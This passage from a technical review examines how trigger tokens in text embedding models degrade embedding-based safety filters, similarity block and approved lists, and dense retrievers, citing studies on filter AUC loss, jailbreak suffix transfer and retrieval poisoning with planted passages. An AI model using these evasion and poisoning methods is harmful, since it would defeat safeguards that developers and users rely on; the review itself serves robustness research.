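|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
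| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | at most 0.42 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.84 | about 0.8 |
| e5-small | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

In four of the five models, u is much closer to the mean norm than to the average similarity of two texts. The clearest case is All-MiniLM-L6-v2, where two random texts have a similarity close to zero but sticky tokens still hold similarities near 0.20.

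Nomic-embed-text-v1 doesn't fit this pattern, because its sticky tokens hold similarities well below the norm of the mean embedding μ. The strongest positive trigger in Liang and colleagues' tests raised the average only to 0.45. A more general explanation is that a sticky token moves texts towards some fixed point p, and their average similarity to other texts is then p · μ. That equals the norm of μ only when p is the mean direction. In sentence-t5-base, p seems to be close to the mean direction, while in nomic-embed-text-v1 it must be some way from it.

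Chen and colleagues similarly conjecture that sticky tokens pull sentences towards a focal point, which they suggest may be the origin, where all entries are 0. A pull towards the origin can't be the whole explanation, because cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector that only shrinks keeps the same similarity to every other vector.

### How a few tokens can outweigh the rest

So far this explains where a text goes, but not how a short string can take it there. In a model that averages token vectors, a string of k tokens added to a text of n tokens gives

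(n·x + k·y) / (n + k)

before rescaling, where x is the average vector of the text's own tokens and y that of the added ones. In the two-axis example, moving the text from (0.84, 0.54) to (0.94, 0.35) takes an added vector about 0.6 times as long as the sum of all the text's own token vectors, even if it points exactly along the mean direction. A short string can't supply that much if its tokens are like any others and leave the rest of the text alone.

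A string can gain weight by repeating tokens, which Liang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both did in their tests. It can also gain weight by using tokens with unusually long vectors. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that in two families of protein models, the tokens marking the start or end of a sequence tend to have much longer vectors than the rest, enough to distort an analysis that included them. Those models process chains of amino acids, so the finding only hints at how text models behave. If special tokens in text models also have long vectors, that would help explain why so many of them are sticky.

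*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) concludes that averaging token vectors loses little information in practice because the vectors within a text lie close together in modern embedding models. A token whose vector lay far from the others would then have an unusually large effect on the average, though the paper doesn't test inserted tokens.

The added string can also change the vectors of the other tokens. Self-attention computes each token's new vector from all the tokens in the text, using weights that add up to 1. In 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, Chen and colleagues compared the weights that an added sticky token and a random ordinary token receive in sentence-t5-base. In the middle layers, sticky tokens received weights above 0.4 much more often. A weight of 0.4 means that the added token accounts for two fifths of the total weight used to compute another token's new vector. If this happens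 throughout the text, the sticky token affects the average through both its own vector and the other tokens' vectors.

The difference between sticky and ordinary tokens was moderate in the first six of the model's twelve layers, then grew and was largest at the end. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a small irregularity that each later layer amplifies. That is plausible, but the experiment covers one model and shows only that high attention and stickiness occur together. They call their analysis preliminary and didn't try a direct test, such as blocking attention to the added token and checking whether similarities still settled near 0.8.

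Embedding models built from large language models may also be sensitive because the embedding of a text lines up with a few of its key tokens. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2025) report this finding from eight such models in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*. An added word that became a key token could have a large influence, even if it were an ordinary word. But it would presumably pull the text towards its own meaning, which fits a negative trigger better than a positive one.

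The end of a text can also affect its embedding. Musacchio, Semeraro and Glavaš (2026) found in *Mind Your Special Tokens!* that embedding models for images and text were sensitive to irrelevant formatting details in the text, and that introducing a dedicated end token removed this sensitivity. Special tokens can therefore stabilise embeddings as well as disturb them, depending on how developers trained the model to use them.

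### Are triggers just rare tokens?

Liang and colleagues suggest that positive triggers are left over from the start of training. Each token's vector starts out random, and training moves the vectors of common tokens into a useful region. That region should exclude positions from which a token would pull every text towards the mean direction, because a common token with that effect would spoil many embeddings. Rare tokens get few updates, so their vectors stay near their random starting points, some of which will happen to be in these harmful positions. Liang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

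*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that some tokens in a model's vocabulary rarely or never appear in its training data, because developers usually build the tokenizer separately and on a smaller dataset. Researchers call these under-trained tokens glitch tokens because entering them can make a language model produce garbled or invented text. Under-training is also a plausible explanation for some sticky tokens, especially unused placeholders and fragments of foreign words in mainly English models. In SFR-Embedding-Mistral, most of the 46 sticky tokens appear to be fragments of words in Cyrillic script.

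But untrained tokens don't always stay at random values. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) recounts that the first known glitch tokens, which Rumbelow and Watkins found in GPT-2 and GPT-3, clustered near the centre of the space of token vectors. They may have kept small starting values or drifted together. An experiment in *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizer design, suggests drift. The researchers added dummy tokens absent from the training data, averaged their vectors, and treated real tokens that pointed in a similar direction as probably under-trained. If the dummy tokens had kept independent random vectors, their average would have had no meaningful direction.

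These models used one table of token vectors for both input and output, so the drift of rare tokens described in the previous section would also affect those tokens' input vectors. The random-start account would be more plausible for models with separate tables, where the drift wouldn't affect the input vectors.

Which kinds of token are sticky is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues found that 22% of sticky tokens contain characters outside the English alphabet, and suggest that limited non-English training data may be responsible. But they don't report how common such tokens are in the full vocabularies. In a multilingual vocabulary they could easily make up more than 22%, in which case they would be under-represented among sticky tokens. Special tokens make up 7% of sticky tokens, which is clearly more than their share, since they are such a small part of any vocabulary.

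Under-trained tokens also look different from sticky ones in at least one family of models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines under-trained tokens in three language models for computer code. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most are non-Latin words or characters, while in StarCoder2 the largest group (44%) comes from variable names. Gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct is built on a closely related Qwen model, but its sticky tokens include many ordinary English verb forms ending in "-ing", which a language model trained on a large part of the internet must have seen very often.

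Rarity can't explain the effect of the start and end markers, because every input to the model contains them. Their effect seems more likely to come from being so common. The mean direction reflects what all embeddings have in common, and these markers are among the few things all texts share. Adding more of them could plausibly move a text towards the mean, though this is still a guess.

Three of the models in Chen and colleagues' study also provide evidence against rarity as the main cause. GritLM-7B, e5-mistral-7b-instruct and SFR-Embedding-Mistral are all built on the language model Mistral 7B and use its vocabulary, so the same tokens were rare when Mistral was first trained. Yet GritLM-7B has 17 sticky tokens, most of them apparently ordinary English words, while e5-mistral-7b-instruct has 31, from seven different scripts, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral has 46, mostly Cyrillic. Differences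 in tolerance don't explain this order, because the model with the most sticky tokens has the strictest tolerance. The developers' later work to turn Mistral into an embedding model must therefore have changed which tokens are sticky.

Rarity probably explains some triggers, such as the unused placeholders, but not most of the 868 tokens. Counting how often each token occurs in a model's training data would show directly whether sticky tokens are rarer than the rest, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues did this.

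## How much do triggers harm a classifier, and do they work across models?

Liang and colleagues trained their own filters to test the triggers. They embedded texts with sentence-t5-base and fitted three kinds of classifier to the embeddings: logistic regression, a small neural network, and a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between harmful and harmless texts. They trained each kind as an input filter for users' requests and, separately, as an output filter for a chatbot's answers. Then they added one positive and one negative trigger and measured the AUC again.

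Both triggers sharply lowered the AUC of all six filters, to what Liang and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. They show these results only in a graph but give exact figures for filters on three larger embedding models: gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, SFR-Embedding-Mistral and e5-mistral-7b-instruct.

### What the tests measured

The texts came from JailbreakBench, which *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) describes as 100 harmful questions with target answers. With so few texts, every AUC is uncertain. An AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts, and about 0.08 with 20 of each. Differences of a few hundredths between two triggers may therefore be due to chance.

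Liang and colleagues don't state which texts carried the trigger. Several AUCs are far below 0.5, which suggests that only the harmful texts did. If the harmless texts had carried it too, both groups would have shifted in much the same way. That could make the groups harder to separate, but it would be unlikely to reverse the order of their scores. A real attack would also put the trigger only in harmful texts, since people with harmless requests have no reason to add it.

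The paper also doesn't state whether the test texts were separate from the training texts, but they probably were. These embeddings have thousands of entries, and a neural network with that many inputs can usually fit a few hundred training texts almost perfectly. Testing on the training texts should therefore have given an AUC close to 1 when no trigger was present. On gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, the network's AUC without a trigger was only 0.88 for inputs and 0.78 for outputs.

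The source of the output filter's texts is also unclear. If they were the benchmark's target answers, the filter was never tested on a real chatbot's replies.

### Results on three larger models

The table gives the AUC of logistic regression on inputs. Each range covers three to five triggers. The unrelated models are sentence-t5-base and nomic-embed-text-v1.

| Embedding model | No trigger | Triggers from unrelated models | Triggers from the same or a related model |
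|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.86 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.60–0.76 (same model) |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.97 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.75–0.87 (same model) |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.95 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.66–0.86 (SFR-Embedding-Mistral) |

Every trigger lowered the AUC, but none reduced any of these filters to guessing. "Close to random guessing" is too strong a description for the two Mistral-based models, whose input filters kept an AUC of at least 0.63 across all three classifiers.

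However, a filter whose AUC still looks respectable can miss many harmful texts. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that the filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless texts. A filter with an AUC of 0.97 then misses about 16% of harmful texts. On SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the weakest borrowed trigger lowers the AUC to 0.90, at which the filter misses about 43%, and the strongest lowers it to 0.73, at which it misses about 78%. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, and Liang and colleagues report no miss rates, so these figures only show the scale of the problem. By the same calculation, the filter on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct misses about 55% of harmful texts even without a trigger, when its AUC is 0.86.

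The choice of classifier mattered a great deal on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. One negative trigger from nomic-embed-text-v1 lowered the neural network's AUC on inputs only from 0.88 to 0.87, but lowered the SVM's from 0.87 to 0.54. Both classifiers received identical embeddings, so the difference comes entirely from their decision boundaries. This fits the point that training texts hardly determine how a classifier treats embeddings unlike any it has seen. On the other two models, the three classifiers' AUCs were mostly within about 0.1 of one another.

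### When the ranking turns round

Output filters on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct did much worse. The strongest trigger found on that model lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.23 for logistic regression and from 0.78 to 0.16 for the neural network.

At an AUC of 0.23, a harmful text with the trigger scores higher than a harmless text only 23% of the time. Unlike random guesses, these scores still carry information about harm, since reversing them would give an AUC of 0.77.

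A reversed ranking is worse for the developer than guessing. A filter that guesses and blocks half of the harmful texts also blocks half of the harmless ones. With a reversed ranking, catching half of the harmful texts generally means blocking well over half of the harmless ones, so no sensible threshold will make the filter useful.

The shrinking that a positive trigger causes can't easily produce reversal. Suppose scores are again bell-shaped and a text at the mean direction scores halfway between typical harmful and typical harmless texts. Shrinking every harmful text to that point would then lower an AUC of 0.82 only to about 0.74. If a text at the mean direction instead scores like a typical harmless text, the AUC would fall to about 0.5. It would fall further only if the filter scored the mean direction as safer than typical harmless text.

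So something other than shrinking must contribute to an AUC of 0.23. The filter may score texts closer to the mean direction as safer, or the trigger may add a harmless meaning of its own. The second explanation is plausible for negative triggers, which also reversed the ranking on this model. One lowered logistic regression's output AUC to 0.32. Liang and colleagues didn't measure how far each trigger moved the texts in any particular direction, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

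### Strings that push the other way

The strings that push texts away from the mean direction didn't weaken Liang and colleagues' filters on sentence-t5-base, and in some cases they raised the AUC.

This null result counts against the idea that positive triggers work only because they move texts outside the band where the classifier had training data. Strings that push texts in the opposite direction also move them towards the edge of that band, yet the filters still worked. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not enough to get a text past the filters, so the direction of the movement must matter.

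Shrinking would explain the difference, since it happens only to texts that move towards the mean direction. A filter that treats closeness to the mean direction as a sign of safety would also explain it. Such a filter would give lower scores to texts that move closer and higher scores to texts that move away, which could account for both a reversed ranking and a raised AUC. But the reversed rankings with published figures come from gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and the null result comes from sentence-t5-base, so one explanation may not cover both. Comparing the weights of a logistic regression with the mean direction would directly test the second explanation.

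The null result also doesn't rule out harm from a stronger push away from the mean direction, because the best of these strings shifted the average similarity between texts only half as far as the best positive trigger did.

The size of the shared direction doesn't predict the damage well either. Chen and colleagues found that the average similarity between entries in a model's vocabulary is 0.26 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, 0.68 in SFR-Embedding-Mistral and 0.74 in e5-mistral-7b-instruct. Yet gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, whose entries are the least alike, had the worst filter failures. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a strong shared direction were the main cause of the damage, though the comparison covers only three models and measures vocabulary entries rather than whole texts.

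### Would any repeated word do the same?

Liang and colleagues don't report testing ordinary words repeated in place of the triggers. Any irrelevant text added to a harmful request will dilute it, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the lost AUC is due to dilution alone. This matters because the borrowed string that most damaged logistic regression on inputs, on all three larger models, is an ordinary English word. The strings that push away from the mean direction are the closest to a control, since they were harmless when added to the same texts. But Liang and colleagues chose them for having the opposite effect, so they don't represent ordinary words.

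Chen and colleagues did include a control, but for other tasks. They ran eleven embedding models on sixteen tasks from a standard benchmark, including finding relevant documents, grouping texts by subject and classifying sentences. They scored each model on clean text, on text containing ordinary tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, and on text containing the model's own sticky tokens. Both kinds of token made up the same share of each text. The table shows some of the most contrasting results, and higher scores are better.

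| Embedding model | Task | Clean text | Ordinary tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | SciFact retrieval | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| sentence-t5-base | NFCorpus retrieval | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | ArguAna retrieval | 64.71 | 63.66 | 55.03 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | STSBenchmark similarity | 84.59 | 81.27 | 67.46 |
| e5-base | Newsgroup clustering | 43.75 | 22.15 | 20.00 |
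| UAE-Large-V1 | Newsgroup clustering | 51.72 | 40.48 | 47.20 |
| instructor-base | Biorxiv clustering | 26.40 | 18.05 | 26.05 |

On SciFact, where the model matches scientific claims with relevant papers, ordinary tokens barely affected sentence-t5-base, but sticky tokens lowered its score by more than 40%, a difference that dilution can't explain. When e5-base grouped newsgroup posts, however, ordinary tokens did about 90% as much damage as sticky tokens. In the last two rows, ordinary tokens did more damage than sticky ones.

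Chen and colleagues report that scores were on average 2.23 points lower with sticky tokens than with ordinary ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017, one-tailed). That average matches 30 comparisons, from five models on six clustering and retrieval tasks. Four of the 30, the SciFact and NFCorpus results for the T5-based models sentence-t5-base and instructor-base, account for 80% of the total difference. The average difference in the other 26 is only 0.5 points. The test also treats all 30 comparisons as independent, although each model appears six times, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

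In the full results for eleven models and sixteen tasks, sticky tokens did more damage than ordinary ones in 113 of 176 comparisons. For the eight smaller models, which have fewer than 400 million parameters, the count was 68 of 128, not much better than chance. For two of the three large models, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, it was 31 of 32, with an average difference of 4.2 points. For the third, GritLM-7B, it was 14 of 16, but this model scored so badly on clean text that its results are hard to interpret.

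Sticky tokens most consistently did more damage than ordinary ones in the models with about 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about size. They describe small models as the most fragile and give UAE-Large-V1 as an example of a larger model that resists sticky tokens. It does, but it has only 335 million parameters.

The three classification tasks most resemble an embedding filter. On these tasks, ordinary tokens lowered the score by an average of 2.7 points and sticky tokens by 3.6. Sentence-t5-base lost less than 3 points on each task, even with sticky tokens, although Liang and colleagues found that filters built on the same model performed close to chance when triggers were used.

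This gap probably arose because the two experiments altered different texts. Chen and colleagues appear to have added tokens to all the texts in a task, so texts from different classes moved together and largely kept their order. The classifier may even have trained on altered texts. An attacker alters only the harmful texts, which move relative to all the others. A filter can therefore be unsafe even if triggers cause only mild losses on ordinary classification tasks. Those mild losses show that a trigger can defeat a filter without destroying the information in an embedding.

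The control supports a special effect of sticky tokens in retrieval with some T5-based models and in nearly every task with two of the large models. Liang and colleagues tested filters on both of those large models, which makes it more likely that at least some of the lost AUC there came from the particular strings. A simple experiment is still missing, which would add random ordinary words to the same JailbreakBench texts as often as the triggers were added and measure the AUC of the same filters.

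### Does one string work on every text?

Liang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to find their triggers, then tested the triggers on harmful questions, a very different kind of writing. The triggers still lowered the AUC, which is good evidence that, at least in English, they don't depend on the subject or style of the texts used to find them.

An AUC describes only a whole collection, so it doesn't show whether a trigger made every harmful question harder to detect or helped most of them evade the filter while leaving some as detectable as before. Chen and colleagues' definition of a sticky token is stricter, but it concerns similarity, which doesn't directly determine whether a filter flags a question.

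Text length is another gap in the evidence, since a fixed string may have less effect as the text around it grows. JailbreakBench consists of questions, whereas real requests can run to several pages. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding more tokens to longer texts, so their downstream results don't show how quickly a fixed string loses its effect.

The evidence for transfer between languages is much weaker. Liang and colleagues base this claim on single examples of English and Chinese conversations with commercial chatbots whose filters are unknown. They report no AUC for a filter on non-English text. Ren and colleagues give some reason to expect transfer in a multilingual model. They found that the mean direction of multilingual-e5-large-instruct hardly changes between English and a mixture of ten languages, so a trigger that moves English texts towards the mean would have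 nearly the same target in other languages. Nobody has tested with a filter whether it would move those texts as far.

### Triggers borrowed from other models

Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers borrowed from other models do almost as much damage as a model's own. This is true for logistic regression on inputs, where the average AUC on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct was 0.71 with borrowed triggers and 0.68 with the model's own, and both averages on SFR-Embedding-Mistral were about 0.83.

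The model's own triggers had a clearer advantage on the output filters of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, where logistic regression averaged 0.43 with borrowed triggers and 0.31 with the model's own. Own triggers were stronger on average for all three classifiers, on both inputs and outputs, by 0.03 to 0.12. An attacker therefore does better by searching the target model directly, but can still do considerable damage with access only to an unrelated model.

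We can't tell from these figures how often a trigger taken from one model works on another. Liang and colleagues write that "some" triggers transfer, and they report results for only four or five from unrelated models on each target. They don't state how many they tried or how they chose the ones they reported. If they picked the most successful, a trigger taken at random from another model would probably do less damage than those reported.

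Triggers from a related model did not clearly work better on e5-mistral-7b-instruct than triggers from unrelated models. The five from SFR-Embedding-Mistral lowered its AUC to 0.79 on average, while the four from unrelated models lowered it to 0.77. We might expect the first group to transfer better because both Mistral models are built on Mistral 7B and split a string into the same tokens, but there are too few triggers to tell the two results apart.

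Liang and colleagues tried the same nine triggers on both Mistral-based models, and the triggers ranked in almost the same order of strength. For logistic regression on inputs, the rank correlation between the two sets of AUCs is 0.96. The same two strings did the most damage to both models, in the same order. An attacker could therefore use one Mistral-based model to choose the best triggers for the other, even if the triggers originally came from elsewhere.

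It is harder to explain why triggers transfer between unrelated models. A word that is a single token in sentence-t5-base may be several tokens in another model. Each model also has its own embedding space, so the mean direction in one has no obvious counterpart in another. Models trained on similar text could have learned to treat the same words in similar ways. Alternatively, many words might do comparable damage when repeated, and a borrowed trigger might have no more effect than other irrelevant words. Chen and colleagues tested each model only with its own sticky tokens, so their control can't show which explanation is right. That would require comparing borrowed triggers with random words on the same filter.

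All the transfers between unrelated models were also from smaller, older embedding models to larger, newer ones. Nobody has reported whether triggers from the large models work on the small ones.

### What predicts transfer between language models?

Researchers have studied transfer in more depth for a related attack, in which a suffix added to a harmful request gets a language model to comply. The suffix targets the language model rather than a filter, so the results are useful for comparison but aren't direct evidence about embeddings.

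A suffix that works across many requests may not work across models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer between models was inconsistent. Models trained to be safe using examples were highly susceptible, and most suffixes found on them also worked on new kinds of unsafe request. Models trained to be safe using preferences between answers were extremely hard to attack, even with suffixes made for them.

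Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four language models and tested how well a suffix made for one request worked on others. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained surprisingly little of the variation in success, less than 5%.

How far a suffix moved the model's internal state along the refusal direction was a much better predictor of whether it would work on new requests. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average internal state for harmful requests and for harmless ones. In all four models, suffixes that moved the state further away from refusal were more likely to work.

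The refusal direction is not the counterpart of the mean direction, which all texts share whether they are harmful or not. Its closest counterpart in an embedding filter is the direction that separates harmful texts from harmless ones. In logistic regression this is the weight vector w, and the effect of a trigger t on a text s follows exactly from the formula for the score. The log of the odds that the text is harmful changes by

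w · (e(s + t) − e(s))

where e(s + t) is the embedding of the text with the trigger. Only movement along w counts, so a trigger can travel a long way towards the mean direction and leave the verdict alone, or move a short way along w and reverse it. Liang and colleagues ranked their positive triggers by movement towards the mean direction, which needs no knowledge of the filter but measures the damage only indirectly. That would help to explain why the size of the shared direction is such a poor guide to lost AUC.

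Studies disagree on whether similar models share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares every pair of 20 open models from three families, in both directions. It measures similarity by whether two models place the same texts close together. No highly similar pair had low attack transfer, but strong attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs.

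Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a strong relationship between similarity and transfer only within model families. Using a different measure of similarity, they report a rank correlation of 0.91 for pairs of models from the same family and −0.34 for pairs from different families, which means that more similar models from different families shared slightly fewer weaknesses. Three other measures gave correlations with the same signs.

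One possible reason is that transfer also depends on how well protected the target is. Suffixes from almost any model, however different, may work on a weakly protected target. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

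The results for embedding filters are similarly mixed. Triggers ranked in nearly the same order of effectiveness on related models, as the correlation within families would suggest, but triggers from unrelated models worked just as well on average. Liang and colleagues tested different classifiers on each embedding model, but they trained all of them on JailbreakBench, so they did not measure transfer between filters with different training data. Two developers who use the same embedding model will collect different examples of harmful text and get different weight vectors. A trigger that moves texts along one developer's w might hardly move them along the other's.

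## What happens when a filter compares texts with stored examples?

A filter that compares texts with stored examples decides by cosine similarity instead of using a weight vector w. Liang and colleagues chose their triggers to change cosine similarity, so we might expect this filter to be more vulnerable than a trained classifier. Whether it is depends on what the examples are and how the filter uses them.

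### Block lists and approved lists

The filter compares each new text with a block list of known harmful texts and blocks it if its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends setting the threshold based on how many false alarms the developer will accept.

An approved list instead holds examples of acceptable requests, and the filter admits only texts that resemble one of them. For instance, a shop's chatbot might answer only questions similar to stored ones about orders and returns.

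A filter can classify a text by a vote among the nearest stored examples, each labeled harmful or harmless, instead of using a fixed similarity threshold. Galinkin and Sablotny's filter does this. The vote depends mainly on the order of the similarities, whereas a threshold depends on how high they are.

One filter in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) finds the five known jailbreaks most similar to a prompt and gives them to a language model, which makes the decision. On unseen variants of known attacks, this filter's performance fell less than that of a logistic regression on embeddings. A trigger could change which examples the language model receives, but it wouldn't hide the prompt's words from the model.

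### What a trigger does to a fixed threshold

In sentence-t5-base, a text has an average similarity of 0.71 to an unrelated text and 0.96 to a rewording of itself, so any threshold between those values seems to separate the two. But if a positive trigger moved the text all the way to the mean direction, its similarities to the unrelated text and the rewording would both be close to 0.84, the model's mean norm.

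At a threshold of 0.90, nothing matches the text any more. At 0.80, everything does. The consequences for the two kinds of list are opposite:

| Filter | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Block list | Misses the harmful text | Blocks every text with the trigger |
| Approved list | Refuses every text with the trigger | Admits the harmful text |

The outcome depends on whether the filter's similarity threshold is above or below the embedding model's mean norm. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) gives a small example that uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to score prompts by their similarity to known jailbreaks. That model's mean norm is 0.19, so a text at its mean direction would have a similarity of about 0.19 to everything. A block list would miss that text at any sensible threshold, and an approved list would refuse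 it.

These figures are averages, but a filter acts on the closest match, so the number of stored examples also matters. In sentence-t5-base, similarities between unrelated texts have a standard deviation of 0.03. If they follow a bell curve, an ordinary harmless text would score above 0.80 against about three of 2,400 unrelated examples, so a threshold of 0.80 suits only a short list of examples.

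A threshold of 0.90 avoids these chance matches, but a long list could still match a text at the mean direction, because some stored examples lie closer to that direction than others. Given the figure of 0.03, the examples' similarities to the mean direction have a standard deviation of at most about 0.025. At that maximum, roughly one example in a hundred would have a similarity above 0.90. A long block list might then catch the text through an unrelated example, and a long approved list might admit it the same way.

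### What the known triggers would achieve

No known trigger for sentence-t5-base reaches this limit. The table compares the limit with the strongest triggers that Liang and colleagues list for the model. The figure of 0.95 is calculated by assuming that the trigger moves a text straight towards the mean direction.

| Trigger | Similarity to an unrelated text | Similarity to a rewording |
|---|---|---|
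| None | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Strongest positive trigger | 0.79 | about 0.95 |
| Strongest negative token | not reported | 0.89 |
| Strongest longer negative trigger | not reported | 0.85 |
| Limit at the mean direction | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The positive trigger would hardly help a text get past a block list, because the text would still have a similarity of about 0.95 to its match. To bring that below 0.90, a trigger would have to raise the average similarity to unrelated texts to about 0.83, which is almost the limit. An approved list with a threshold of 0.80 is more vulnerable. The average similarity of 0.79 is so close to the threshold that a harmful text would probably exceed it for at least one example, unless the list were very short.

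Negative triggers are the bigger threat to a block list. With an average similarity of 0.85 to a rewording, most harmful texts would fall below a threshold of 0.90, though most would still exceed 0.80. Negative triggers offer no obvious way past an approved list, because they move a text away from its match but not towards an approved example.

Other models may be much more vulnerable. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest negative trigger lowered the similarity between a text and its rewording to 0.34, while ordinary unrelated texts average 0.81. To catch such a text, a block list would need a similarity threshold so low that it would also block nearly everything else.

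These predictions come from similarities between Wikipedia texts, because Liang and colleagues tested only trained classifiers. A new jailbreak may be less similar to a stored one than a Wikipedia text is to its simplified version, in which case the similarity scores of matches and non-matches would be closer together.

### When the nearest examples vote

Voting should cope better with the known triggers. With the strongest positive trigger, the true match has a similarity of about 0.95 and unrelated examples average 0.79, so the match is still the nearest neighbour. With the strongest negative trigger, the match has a similarity of 0.85. The closest of 2,400 unrelated examples would reach only about 0.81 by chance, so the match should still be nearest, provided the trigger doesn't also move the text towards some of those examples.

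A filter can find the matching stored example and still misclassify the text. If it counts five neighbours and only one is a true match, the other four can outvote it.

If a trigger moved every text's embedding to the mean direction, all texts would have the same nearest neighbours, and the filter would give the same verdict on a recipe and a request for help with a crime. Only about 9% of the prompts in Galinkin and Sablotny's collection are jailbreaks, so if jailbreaks and harmless prompts lie equally close to the mean direction, the vote would almost always be "harmless". A developer can check this in advance by looking up the mean vector's nearest neighbours.

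Hubs are stored items that come up for an unusually large number of different queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) lists getting past content filters among the ways attackers can exploit them. Most of the evidence on hubs comes from search.

### One planted passage, many searches

A dense retriever is a search system that embeds every passage in a collection in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Many chatbots use one to look up documents before they answer. If the collection includes text from the public, such as forum posts, an attacker can plant a passage designed to be retrieved for queries it doesn't answer.

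Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested this on five retrievers. They designed adversarial passages using one set of questions, then measured the share of unseen questions from the same dataset for which at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The table gives that share for a collection of 2.6 million passages.

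| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained for search | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on one dataset | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |

The well-known result, in which one passage is returned for most questions, therefore occurred in only one model, and further training of that model almost eliminated it. With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, all five retrievers returned one or more of them for at least half of the questions.

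Passages designed for Contriever also worked on other subjects. Fifty of them appeared in the results for 94% of questions in a finance collection, and for about 70% in the most resistant collection. But they hardly transferred between models, with a success rate below 0.5% between the two versions of Contriever and zero between different model families.

By contrast, the triggers that Liang and colleagues borrowed from unrelated models still did considerable damage. But their test set a much lower standard, because a trigger only has to lower a harmful text's score, while a planted passage has to outrank millions of others.

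In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) used a stronger method on nine retrievers and a collection of 8.8 million passages. They counted only the top ten results, and every planted passage had to begin with a message of the attacker's choice. Ten planted passages aimed at a single topic were enough to reach the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine models. When the target was queries of every kind, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them on most models, and a single passage achieved almost nothing.

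The mean direction helps explain why the general attack is much harder. In a model like sentence-t5-base, a passage at the mean direction would have an average similarity of 0.84 to a random query, far above the usual 0.71. But the tenth most similar of 8.8 million unrelated passages would reach about 0.85 by chance, if similarities follow a bell curve that far from the average. Queries on one topic are more alike, so a passage near their average can be much closer to each of them.

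Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and planted ten passages promoting it. The brand appeared in the top ten results for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone, while ten ordinary advertisements for it never reached the top ten. They also planted ten passages designed for search queries about Harry Potter in a chatbot's library of the Harry Potter books. The chatbot's search retrieved at least one of these passages for 65% of 20 questions about the character, and 35% of the answers turned negative towards him.

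The models differed greatly throughout. Four of the nine retrievers rank passages by the dot product u · v without rescaling the embeddings to length one, so a passage can rank higher just because its vector is long. These four models tended to be more vulnerable, and Contriever was the most vulnerable. A filter that uses cosine similarity doesn't have this weakness.

Among the models that use cosine similarity, those that gave random texts more similar embeddings tended to be easier to attack. E5, for example, was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a correlation in a handful of models and leave the cause to later work. The link between similarity and vulnerability is still closer here than for trained classifiers, which makes sense because a search system uses similarity directly.

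Newer models are still vulnerable. Two retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif added later, one built on the language model Qwen3, were about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) again reports large differences between models, datasets and numbers of planted passages. In tests on two models in *TROPT* (2026), ten passages in a collection of about 8 million came up for 72% to 76% of unseen queries on one topic.

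### What carries over to safety filters

The same geometry applies when a filter compares texts with stored examples. A single vector can be similar to a great many texts, and to far more in some embedding models than in others. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the score is the same whether the attacker's text is the stored one or the new one.

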